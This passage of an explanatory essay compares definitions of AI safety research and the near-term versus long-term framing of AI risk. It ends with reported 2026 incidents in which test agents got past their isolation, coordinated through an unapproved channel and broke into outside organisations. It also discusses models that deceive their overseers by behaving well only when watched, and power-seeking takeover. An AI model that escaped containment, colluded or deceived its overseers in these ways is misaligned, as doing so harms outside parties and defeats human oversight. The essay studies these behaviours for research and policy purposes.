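| Chatbot Arena | People vote for the better of two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues call the results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena high "even by the standards of capabilities metrics". That is true of MT-Bench, but the Chatbot Arena figure is slightly below their own average of 67.5%. This doesn't affect their main point. A company could climb either ranking by training a bigger model, so a higher rank is weak evidence of safety.

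The paper cautions that these benchmarks may not capture the cases that worry alignment researchers. A model that pleases users in conversation might still resist shutdown when acting as an agent, and neither benchmark would detect it. The result is therefore strong evidence against using such rankings to measure safety, but weak evidence about whether alignment will improve as models do.

A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, gives the results for other topics. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities, including those for truthfulness and for resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Benchmarks for bias and for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had relatively low correlations. Two correlations were clearly negative, because more capable models were more sycophantic (they more often repeated the user's preferred answer) and knew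 more that could help someone build weapons.

The negative results fit the 2021 rule best because they are cases where more capable models are less safe. But Ren and colleagues propose a looser definition, in which AI safety for ML researchers should be a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This definition doesn't mention the long term or rare events. Bias qualifies because larger models do not reliably become less biased, so research on hiring models has a better claim to be safety research under this definition than work that raises a model's score on MT-Bench. A low correlation doesn't prove that a bias benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, but it does mean that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

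The test's correlation shows how consistently a safety score rises with capabilities, but not how much it rises. If every model scored between 70.0 and 70.5, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, but the difference would be too small for any company to advertise. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* made a similar point and suggested measuring how much a benchmark's score increases as capabilities improve. The test also leaves out benchmarks that only check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, since nobody is trying to improve a model's score on those.

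Correlations can also change as models improve. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues noted that language models produced more misconceptions as they grew, which made truthfulness a good fit for their rule. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark later rose with scale, and the same may happen with sycophancy. So a topic can count as safety research for one generation of models and as capabilities research for the next, even though a false answer does the same harm in both.

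## What other definitions are in use, and what does each count as safety research?

Engineers defined safety long before neural networks existed, and several researchers have applied their definitions to ML. These definitions are based on harm and don't depend on whether a larger model would fix the problem.

### Risk and uncertainty

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines ML safety as minimising both the risk and the uncertainty of harms. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if it affects people severely enough, so a poor film recommendation doesn't qualify. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is when the probabilities are unknown, but more data could in principle reveal them. For example, a bank that has lent to thousands of nurses faces risk when it lends to more of them, because it can estimate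 how many will default. If a deep-sea diver applies and the bank has never lent to one, it faces uncertainty because it has no such data.

Ordinary training deals only with risk. Let *x* be the description of a case, *y* the correct answer and *h*(*x*) the model's prediction. The loss function *L* measures how far the prediction is from the answer. Developers would like to minimise the average loss over every case the model could meet, *R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)], but they have only *m* training examples. So they minimise the average over those:

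*R*_emp(*h*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *L*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), with *i* running from 1 to *m*.

This is empirical risk minimisation, the principle behind most modern ML. If the examples come from the same population as the future cases, *R*_emp gets close to the true average as *m* grows.

But a model with a low average error can still be dangerous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition. Model A misdiagnoses 50 of these patients and 198 of the others, for a total of 248 errors. Model B misdiagnoses 5 of these patients and 250 of the others, for a total of 255. If every error counts the same, empirical risk minimisation selects model A, even though it misdiagnoses half the patients with the rare condition.

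Like Amodei and colleagues, Varshney and Alemzadeh worry about distributional shift. Some kinds of case may be missing from the training examples, and the model's answers in those cases depend on the assumptions its designers built in. The mathematics also guarantees good average performance only over many cases, so a hospital that uses a model on a handful of patients could do much worse than the average. The loss function usually measures the distance between a prediction and the correct answer, which may have little to do with how much a mistake harms a person.

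One of their own projects, a model for approving solar panel loans to poor people in rural India, shows the last problem. Including the applicant's surname made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate, but surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste, and using them made the decisions less fair. A lender who looked only at accuracy would have kept the surname. Removing it doesn't guarantee fairness, since other features may carry the same information.

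Another project predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. The developers insisted on rules that people could read, which let them notice that some of the predictions relied on a pattern that would not hold in future: contracts binding staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM had bought their company. A person reviewed rare cases, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Engineers would call the readable rules "inherently safe design", which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, and the human review a way to "fail safely", as an electrical fuse does.

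Varshney and Alemzadeh also adapt the safety factor, the extra strength that an engineer gives a beam beyond its expected load. They apply it to fairness by limiting how much worse the model may treat a protected group:

(risk of harm in the protected group) / (risk of harm in the rest) ≤ 5/4.

If a hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men, it passes only if it wrongly rejects at most 12.5% of qualified women. This limit assumes that risk is measured per person. The printed formula instead adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size, so the model would pass almost regardless of how it treated a small group.

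Earlier the same year, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, sorted applications into two types. Type A applications support decisions that can change people's lives, such as diagnoses, loans and prison sentences. Type B applications have low stakes and run at large scale, such as choosing a video's compression level or the top news story on a web page. Developers of Type B systems can train on billions of examples and test constantly, so these systems also involve less uncertainty. Varshney concluded that minimising the average loss is enough for Type B, but that Type A also needs safety strategies.

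The joint paper replaces the two types with three settings: machines that act on the physical world, decisions about people, and data products such as advertising. Varshney and Alemzadeh mostly exclude data products from safety. An advertising algorithm might make someone's life worse by showing her a lower-paid job instead of a better one, but they don't regard such a "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue. By this standard, a hiring model that rejects women is a safety issue, but an advertising model that keeps them from hearing about the vacancy is not, even though they may lose the same job either way. The distinction seems to depend on how easily someone can trace the harm.

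Varshney's two types are harder to apply to general-purpose language models. The same chatbot can write a birthday poem and give advice about chest pain, so the types can classify its uses but not the model itself.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with hazards in aircraft, medical equipment and other complex machinery, much of it run by software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. A system here includes the AI model, the people who operate it or are subject to its decisions, and the institutions around them. Safety depends on how they all interact, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to establish it.

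Leveson argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each. Highly accurate face recognition can still do grave harm if the people using it want to marginalise a minority. Errors in weather models seldom endanger flights, because crews get live measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

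Predictive policing shows how a repair to the model can fail. Suppose developers adjust a crime-prediction model until it meets a fairness measure. Officers still decide whom to stop, and if they stop more people in certain neighbourhoods, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests become data for the next version of the model. An analyst who studies only the model would miss this loop, but could look for it from the start by treating the police force as part of the system.

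In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt or lost their homes. Dobbe analyses the case using four conditions that a controller, whether a person, a program or both, has to meet: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. The Dutch system could act on families, but it worked from illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation does to a household. Dobbe argues that an analysis that included those effects would have led to proper legal protection for families who disputed the verdict, so in his view due process can be a safety measure.

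Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked ML practitioners about two engineering methods for this kind of analysis. One is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst lists what each part or step of a system has to do, how it could fail, and why. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. Suppose a hiring tool's ranking step marks down women. That failure might score 8 for severity, 7 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, because hardly anyone would notice it. The product is 504 out of a possible 1,000. A crash of the results page might score 3 × 5 × 1 = 15, so the firm should deal with the marking down first.

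Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to avoid. The analyst maps who controls what and what feedback they get, then asks what would happen if a controller acted wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. In the hiring example, the recruiter controls who gets an interview. The firm sees how well its new staff perform, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If the tool keeps rejecting good candidates, the recruiter will get no feedback about it, even though all the software is working as designed.

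In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners working on the social and ethical risks of ML at six companies. They had no common definition of these risks. Some meant harm to users or society, some meant breaches of the company's published principles, and others meant violations of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Participants from four of the companies reported formal review teams or programmes, but several people said that product teams are rewarded for launching products, so safety work looks like a delay.

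Rismani and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA could both give this work a useful structure. The evidence for that is thin, since the participants had no expertise in safety engineering and heard about each method for roughly five minutes. The interviews suggest that practitioners would welcome more structure, but they can't show whether either method would prevent harm.

Safety engineers also disagree about which of their methods suit AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does not. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures come from the design, and in ML the design determines only how a model learns. What it learns depends on the data.

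Khlaaf's main complaint is that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. On her account, an aligned system meets a requirement by doing what its designers or users want, while safety concerns the harm that may still result. For example, a system requirement for a self-driving car may be that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user driving at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

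Hendrycks and colleagues made alignment one of the four areas of ML safety in 2021, while Khlaaf says it should not even count as a subset of safety. Some of this disagreement is about words, because a goal like "respect human values" already rules out a good deal of harm. But under either usage, Khlaaf is right that a company that gives its system a well-meant goal still has to look for ways the system could hurt people while pursuing it.

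Khlaaf proposes that developers state an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a self-driving car, this might be motorways in clear weather. General-purpose models have no such limits, so an auditor faces an endless list of uses. She would assess each use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Within each use, the auditor lists the hazards and grades them by severity and likelihood. One hazard she gives is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. She grades its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

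Dobbe's 2025 paper responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published the week before. The report defines an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe replies that a model can't be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. This objection is strong against a company that tests a model's answers and then advertises the model as safe. It is less helpful to a developer who must decide whether to release a general-purpose model before anyone knows where people will use it, because tests of the model may be most of the available evidence.

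A proposal by Weidinger and colleagues (2023), which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, includes such tests in a wider evaluation of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its "sociotechnical" approach studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The harms it covers range from bias, misinformation and leaks of private data to economic inequality and the energy used in training. Weidinger and colleagues also include "extreme" risks such as new kinds of cyberattack, and they argue that generative AI is breaking down the division between ethics and safety research.

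A layered evaluation of the hiring model would examine the rankings, then how recruiters use them, then the effects on a labour market where many firms use the same model. If fifty firms rely on the model, a quirk that slightly lowers one applicant's score could deprive her of fifty interviews, even though the quirk may look trivial in a test of the rankings.

### Safety and security

Hendrycks and colleagues treat defence against attackers as part of ML safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, prefer to separate safety from security. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

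Lin and colleagues explain the difference between accidents and attacks with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it and checks that the numbers match. A checksum won't reveal tampering by an attacker, because she can compute a new one for the altered message. To catch her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues conclude that accidents and attacks call for different tools, and often for different experts.

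Under this division, safety covers bias, unfamiliar conditions and a future system's pursuit of power. Security covers poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs crafted to fool a classifier. The two affect each other. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that relies too readily on its inputs is easier to attack.

Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. This usually gives the same answer as a test of intent, but not when someone deliberately misuses a model. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen and it simply tells him, Khlaaf's definition makes this a safety problem because the system is harming the world. Lin and colleagues generally assign deliberate misuse to security, but their formal definition of security doesn't clearly cover this case, since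 the terrorist hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. They also list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety.

The harm caused by a surveillance system that works as its owner intended is not an accident under the 2016 definition. It also fits neither category in the division by intent, because it involves neither a mistake nor an attack.

### Three conceptions of the field

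The definitions so far mostly describe what makes a system safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead ask what makes research AI safety research, and they distinguish three answers.

Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, whether those harms are large or small, present or future. This definition is broad, but it excludes work that isn't mainly about reducing harm, such as explaining an automated decision because people are owed an explanation, or designing AI that gives citizens new forms of political representation.

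The Catastrophic Conception focuses on catastrophes from future systems, so work on bias, misinformation, privacy or the environment is peripheral to safety research or outside it.

Under the Engineering Conception, research counts as safety research to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and recommending ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view suggested in Weidinger and colleagues, but note that other authors claim only that AI developers can learn from safety engineering, which someone could accept under any of the three conceptions.

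### Eight projects compared

The table applies seven definitions to eight projects. "Risk and uncertainty" is Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, "system safety" is the view of Dobbe and Khlaaf, and "unintended harm" is Lin and colleagues' definition. "Part" means a project counts only in part or under some condition. An asterisk marks an answer inferred from a definition's wording because its authors don't discuss that kind of project directly.

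| Project | 2021 definition | Risk and uncertainty | System safety | Unintended harm | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a hiring tool for bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes* |
| Making cars read unusual or altered stop signs | Yes | Yes | Part* | Part | Yes | No* | Yes |
| Testing whether outsiders can extract private training data | No | Part* | Part | No | Yes | No | Part* |
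| Testing whether a model knows how to make a bioweapon | Yes* | Part* | Part* | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| Testing whether a model deceives its overseers | Yes | Yes* | Part* | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Studying job losses from AI | No* | No* | Part* | No* | Yes | No | No* |
| Arguing from theory that advanced AI would seek power | No* | No* | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Setting up appeals for people whom an AI decision has harmed | No* | Yes* | Yes | No* | Part | No* | Part* |

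Many definitions count the bias audit as safety research. Dobbe lists such audits among the ways an organisation learns whether its system is still safe, and Varshney and Alemzadeh include fairness in their safety factor. Hendrycks and colleagues list fairness as a related field, so the answer under the 2021 definition is a debatable "no". The Catastrophic Conception excludes the audit because the harm from bias is not catastrophic.

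Lin and colleagues would call an odd-looking stop sign a safety problem if snow caused it, and a security problem if someone had put stickers on it to fool the car. Dobbe would count better sign-reading as a gain in reliability, which helps only if the rest of the system (the brakes, the driver, the rules about where the car may go) turns it into fewer crashes. The "no" under the Catastrophic Conception applies to a project about today's cars, and would change if a researcher adapted the same technique for future agents.

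Khlaaf treats privacy as an overlap between safety and security. Lin and colleagues place the extraction of private data under security, but a leak without an attacker would presumably fall under safety. Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, whether a leak is a safety problem depends on what was leaked. A patient's HIV status could pass their threshold for harm, but a list of favourite films probably would not.

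The bioweapon test concerns an enormous harm that a person would have to cause, perhaps years later. The harm's severity and uncertainty fit Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition well, but they also ask whether people would be harmed immediately. In Dobbe's view, the model's answers are one part of a system that includes laboratories, suppliers and controls on dangerous materials, so the test can't show how safe that system is.

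The definitions come closest to agreeing on the deception test. A model that behaves well only while people are watching creates the gap between testing and use that Varshney and Alemzadeh worry about. It also blurs the distinction between safety and security. Lin and colleagues mean human adversaries, including malicious insiders, and a model that deliberately misleads its overseers behaves rather like an insider. The table lists the test under safety because no person set out to attack the system.

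Only the Safety Conception plainly includes the study of job losses. An employer who replaces staff with software usually means to do so, and the software may work perfectly, so the harm is neither an accident nor an attack. Economists also use different methods from safety engineers, and their work is not ML research under the 2021 definition. An STPA analyst could list lost jobs among the losses to avoid, but would study a particular system rather than the whole economy, which is why system safety is marked "part".

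Whether work on power-seeking counts as safety research can depend on its method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the Engineering Conception excludes theoretical work like the argument about power-seeking. That argument is not ML research either. If a researcher with the same worry instead trained agents and measured how often they tried to gain power, the project would count under both the Engineering Conception and the 2021 definition.

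Dobbe disagrees with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about appeals because they see different purposes in them. For Dobbe, an appeal can stop a wrong decision from ruining a family. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that accountability aims mainly at justice for people whom a system has already harmed, though it can also help reduce harm. Whether an appeals process counts as safety under the Safety Conception could therefore depend on its design. An appeals office that only pays compensation would provide justice, but it would also help prevent further mistakes if it reported each overturned decision to the developers.

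## Is near-term versus long-term a sound way to sort the risks?

Testing whether a model knows how to make a bioweapon is hard to classify as near-term or long-term research, because the model exists today but an attack might come years from now, or never. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that researchers use the two labels to answer several different questions at once, which would explain the difficulty.

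### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions of the near-term versus long-term distinction. "Capabilities" is how advanced the AI system is, and "impacts" is how soon it affects society. "Certainty" is how well people understand the problem, and "extremity" is how large the harm could be. Only capabilities and impacts have to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as motives, with some researchers choosing problems they can study with confidence and others choosing problems where the most is at stake.

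Writers often switch dimensions in the middle of a definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers as an example. He defines near-term issues by their impacts, as those society already faces, but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. A present system whose worst effects come in thirty years fits neither description. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), contrast immediate challenges with longer-term concerns that are "less certain", so their labels depend partly on certainty.

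The table rates three risks along the four dimensions. The ratings are rough judgements. The middle risk comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone, who ask how AI that needs a lot of personal data may change people's expectations of privacy.

| Dimension | Biased hiring model | Fading expectations of privacy | Takeover by a very capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Present systems | Present systems | Far beyond present systems |
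| Impacts | Immediate | Gradual, over years or decades | Later |
| Certainty | High | Medium, because the data collection is easier to observe than its effect on people's expectations | Low |
| Extremity | Serious for each applicant, but far from a global catastrophe | Moderate, or severe if it weakens democracy | Extinction or permanent loss of control |

The hiring model is near-term on all four dimensions, and the takeover is long-term on all four. Privacy is near-term for capabilities, long-term for impacts and in between for the other two. If each dimension had only two values, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and the usual labels would describe two of them. Prunkl and Whittlestone stress that each dimension is a spectrum, which leaves room for many more risks in between. They worry that researchers neglect these intermediate risks, such as the effects of AI on particular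 industries over the next five to ten years.

Even the impacts dimension combines when a harm begins with how long it lasts. A hiring model that keeps women out of a profession does harm as soon as a firm uses it, and the women's families may still be poorer a generation later. Calling this risk "near-term" because the harm starts soon wrongly suggests that it will also end soon.

The dimensions also affect one another. Nobody has data on human extinction caused by AI, so a researcher who wants to prevent the most extreme harms must accept a lot of uncertainty. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between extremity and certainty is a main reason for the divide between the two communities. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection that nobody could work on the problem productively yet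 is more about certainty than about dates.

Confusing the dimensions can lead people to argue about the wrong question. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not a threat to humanity, because most of them didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom mainly disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk in advance, which a survey about dates could not have settled.

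Clearer labels won't remove every disagreement. Some people think we have a special duty to people alive today, or to whoever is worst off, and may work on fairness whatever they believe about superintelligence. People also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state such assumptions openly and to say whether "long-term" refers to a system or to its effects. Doing so takes little effort and at least lets the two sides see what they disagree about.

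### Five attempts to join the two sides

Baum wants to replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. He thinks near-term and long-term societalists could work together on professional norms, technical research and policy.

Most AI researchers work on present systems, so Baum would first persuade them to care about present issues such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. If caring about such issues becomes a lasting norm, researchers will still follow it when the systems now considered long-term arrive. Some may also start to think about future generations. For technical research, he points to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which both factions praised, according to co-author Dario Amodei. In policy, a lawyer who studies self-driving cars today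 learns things about AI that she will need later.

Baum's evidence that norms last comes mostly from analogies, such as norms against slavery and racism. It's hard to know whether a norm among AI researchers would survive strong commercial pressure. He also suggests that laws use general wording that stays relevant as technology changes, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". A court couldn't apply this without deciding which benefits count most, which is what the two factions disagree about. Baum accepts that societalists would keep arguing about it, as people do in ordinary politics.

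Baum also rewrites a passage by Kate Crawford, who had called fear of superintelligence a distraction from discrimination. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph, and the serious issues include both discrimination and a possible threat to humanity. Both factions could accept the new passage, but only because it leaves out Crawford's objection.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh give each side a practical reason to take the other seriously. The research directions, policies and collaborations that people choose now could affect long-term outcomes, so researchers who care about the distant future should care about those choices. Researchers who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, a regulator writing rules for hiring software could ask whether the same rules would work for an agent that does the hiring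 by itself.

These are good reasons for near-term and long-term researchers to read each other's papers, but they don't determine how a funder should divide a budget. They also depend on assumptions. A forecast helps only if it is reasonably accurate, and today's policies affect later systems only if those systems and the politics around them are similar enough to today's.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, think people exaggerate that last problem. They propose that the two sides agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them, which constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement". Such agreements suit cases where people can't settle a disagreement soon but have to act on a shared practical problem. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a successful example.

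They suggest four areas where it could work for AI:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation
- limits on the use of AI to watch and steer citizens

People could support the same limits in the last area for different reasons. Someone with a near-term view may want to protect citizens from companies and governments that manipulate them now, while someone with a long-term view may fear that one generation could use such tools to make its own values permanent.

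Stix and Maas support their case with history. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases illustrate the idea but are weak evidence that unity causes success, because governments had their own reasons for what they did.

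Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. The agreement is brittle because nobody has worked out its limits. For example, both sides might support a review before developers publish risky research, but then disagree when a company wants to release a complete model for anyone to download. Researchers who audit models for bias may welcome the access, while those who fear loss of control may want to keep the model private. Agreeing early can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the parties agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI", they neither settle on a policy nor debate their differences honestly. Stix and Maas therefore want each agreement to name a specific measure.

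Writers for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, make a more specific proposal. They argue that serious harms of both kinds require oversight at every major stage, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning. They also argue that many steps against present harms are first steps towards regulating advanced systems. An inspector with access to a company's training process could serve both purposes, but she would still have to decide whether to spend her time testing for discrimination or for dangerous skills.

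Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, offer a way to make that choice. They borrow the risk matrix from corporate risk management, a grid of likelihood against impact. As an illustration, they rate extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company, where competent managers would plan both to prevent spills this year and to prepare for changes that could end the whole business.

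The comparison works less well when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at one in a hundred. Both might write "low" on the matrix. But with about eight billion people alive, the first estimate implies an expected loss of 8,000 lives and the second implies 80 million. The matrix would not show this ten-thousandfold difference, or the equally large difference in what the experts might want to spend on the risk.

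Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse the exercise, on the grounds that choosing which risks to discuss is a use of power and that even filling in a box for extinction concedes something. They recommend separating the evaluation of a risk from the politics of talking about it. That advice is useful for people who accept the separation, but these critics reject it.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

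The five proposals mostly keep present harms and existential risk as separate categories and suggest ways to work on both. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

She calls the conventional picture "decisive" risk. In it, a misaligned superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Each resource the system gains helps it gain more, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. "Accumulative" risk comes from many AI systems, none of them superintelligent. They cause smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken society, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

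Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040 and goes roughly as follows.

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda become so common that people stop trusting news and officials, and even messages that seem to come from friends.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, with few new ones in their place. The world economy has split into rival blocs, and automated trading makes markets less stable.
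3. Criminals use AI to attack networks of household devices and then, with growing success, power grids and communications.
4. A coordinated attack blacks out large areas on three continents. Markets crash, and protests and riots follow.
5. People no longer agree on whom to believe, so governments struggle to restore order. Errors in AI systems grow worse in the confusion and disrupt hospitals and communications.
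6. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, this path starts with systems not much more advanced than present ones and ends with the most extreme harm. Classifying fake videos as "near-term" and extinction as "long-term" would hide the connection between them. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm contributes to existential risk, so the path gives no general reason to treat each biased hiring model as a threat to civilisation.

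Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in her example is an attack on power grids across three continents, which would be a disaster in a healthy society too. This weakens the example, because the reader can't tell how much of the collapse comes from years of erosion and how much from the attack. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord for the view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. He could answer that the blackout is that moment and that everything before it is background.

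The last step, from war to permanent collapse, needs the most support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast and far, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections can also help, since regions that still have power can send food and engineers to those that don't.

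Much depends on whether society repairs itself faster than AI damages it. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, makes this easier to see. Let *R* be a society's resilience, from 0 (the smallest shock brings it down) to 1 (full strength). Every year, disruptions take away an amount *d*, and repairs restore a fraction *r* of whatever is missing. Next year's resilience is then

*R* − *d* + *r*(1 − *R*).

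Resilience settles where the yearly damage equals the yearly repair, at *R* = 1 − *d*/*r*. The numbers below are invented.

| Yearly damage *d* | Repair rate *r* | Resilience settles at | Survives a shock of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.2 | No |

Doubling the damage leaves this society weaker but able to survive. It becomes fragile when the repair rate also halves. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore holds only if AI harms the means of repair, such as trusted news, working courts and cooperation between countries, as well as causing more incidents. She claims that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions accumulate, and this claim needs to be tested.

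Researchers could compare how long places take to recover from similar blackouts or bank failures. Kasirzadeh's view would gain support if recovery slowed over the years, especially where people encountered more AI-generated falsehoods, or if failures spread between sectors more often as those sectors adopted AI. It would lose support if recovery times held steady while incidents multiplied, which would mean institutions were adapting, or if trust fell just as fast in places that hardly use AI. None of these measurements would show whether a global collapse could be permanent, though studies of food stocks, spare parts and backup power might help.

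Critics may also object that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring, and she regards the paperclip scenario as too simple to be realistic. But a realistic model can still be untestable, and she acknowledges that researchers do not yet have good thresholds, early warning signs or ways to calculate how small risks combine. She recommends computer simulations as a next step. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk, but without estimates of either, there is little reason to think it is more plausible.

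The distinction is still useful for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI for decisive risk, somewhat like the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants bodies in different sectors to monitor disruptions and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Without sharing data, an energy regulator and a media regulator could each see a tolerable problem and miss their combined effect.

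### What 2026 did to the time labels

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term". In 2020, the most ambitious forecast he knew of put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if leading experts expected it within the decade.

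His argument relies on forecasts, which may be wrong, and he notes that they are shorter among people closer to Silicon Valley. But whichever forecasts are right, a risk labelled "long-term" because of its expected date can become "near-term" as soon as a forecaster changes her mind, even though the risk itself is the same. A description like "needs a system that can outwit its overseers" doesn't depend on a forecast, and stays accurate until someone builds such a system.

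In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

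Ten years earlier, Russell and colleagues had listed "containers" for untrusted AI among their long-term research topics. By the summer of 2026, agents had gone beyond the limits of a test, worked together without permission and harmed outsiders. This kind of conduct was now near-term on three of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, because existing systems had done it, the effects were immediate, and investigators had documented it. Only extremity had not changed, since the damage was far from catastrophic.

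The events also make it hard to assign each risk to one community, because researchers from different communities would study the same logs. A researcher with a long-term framing would study why the agents went beyond their task and how to contain more capable ones. A safety engineer like Dobbe would ask who designed the tests, what the agents could reach and who was watching.

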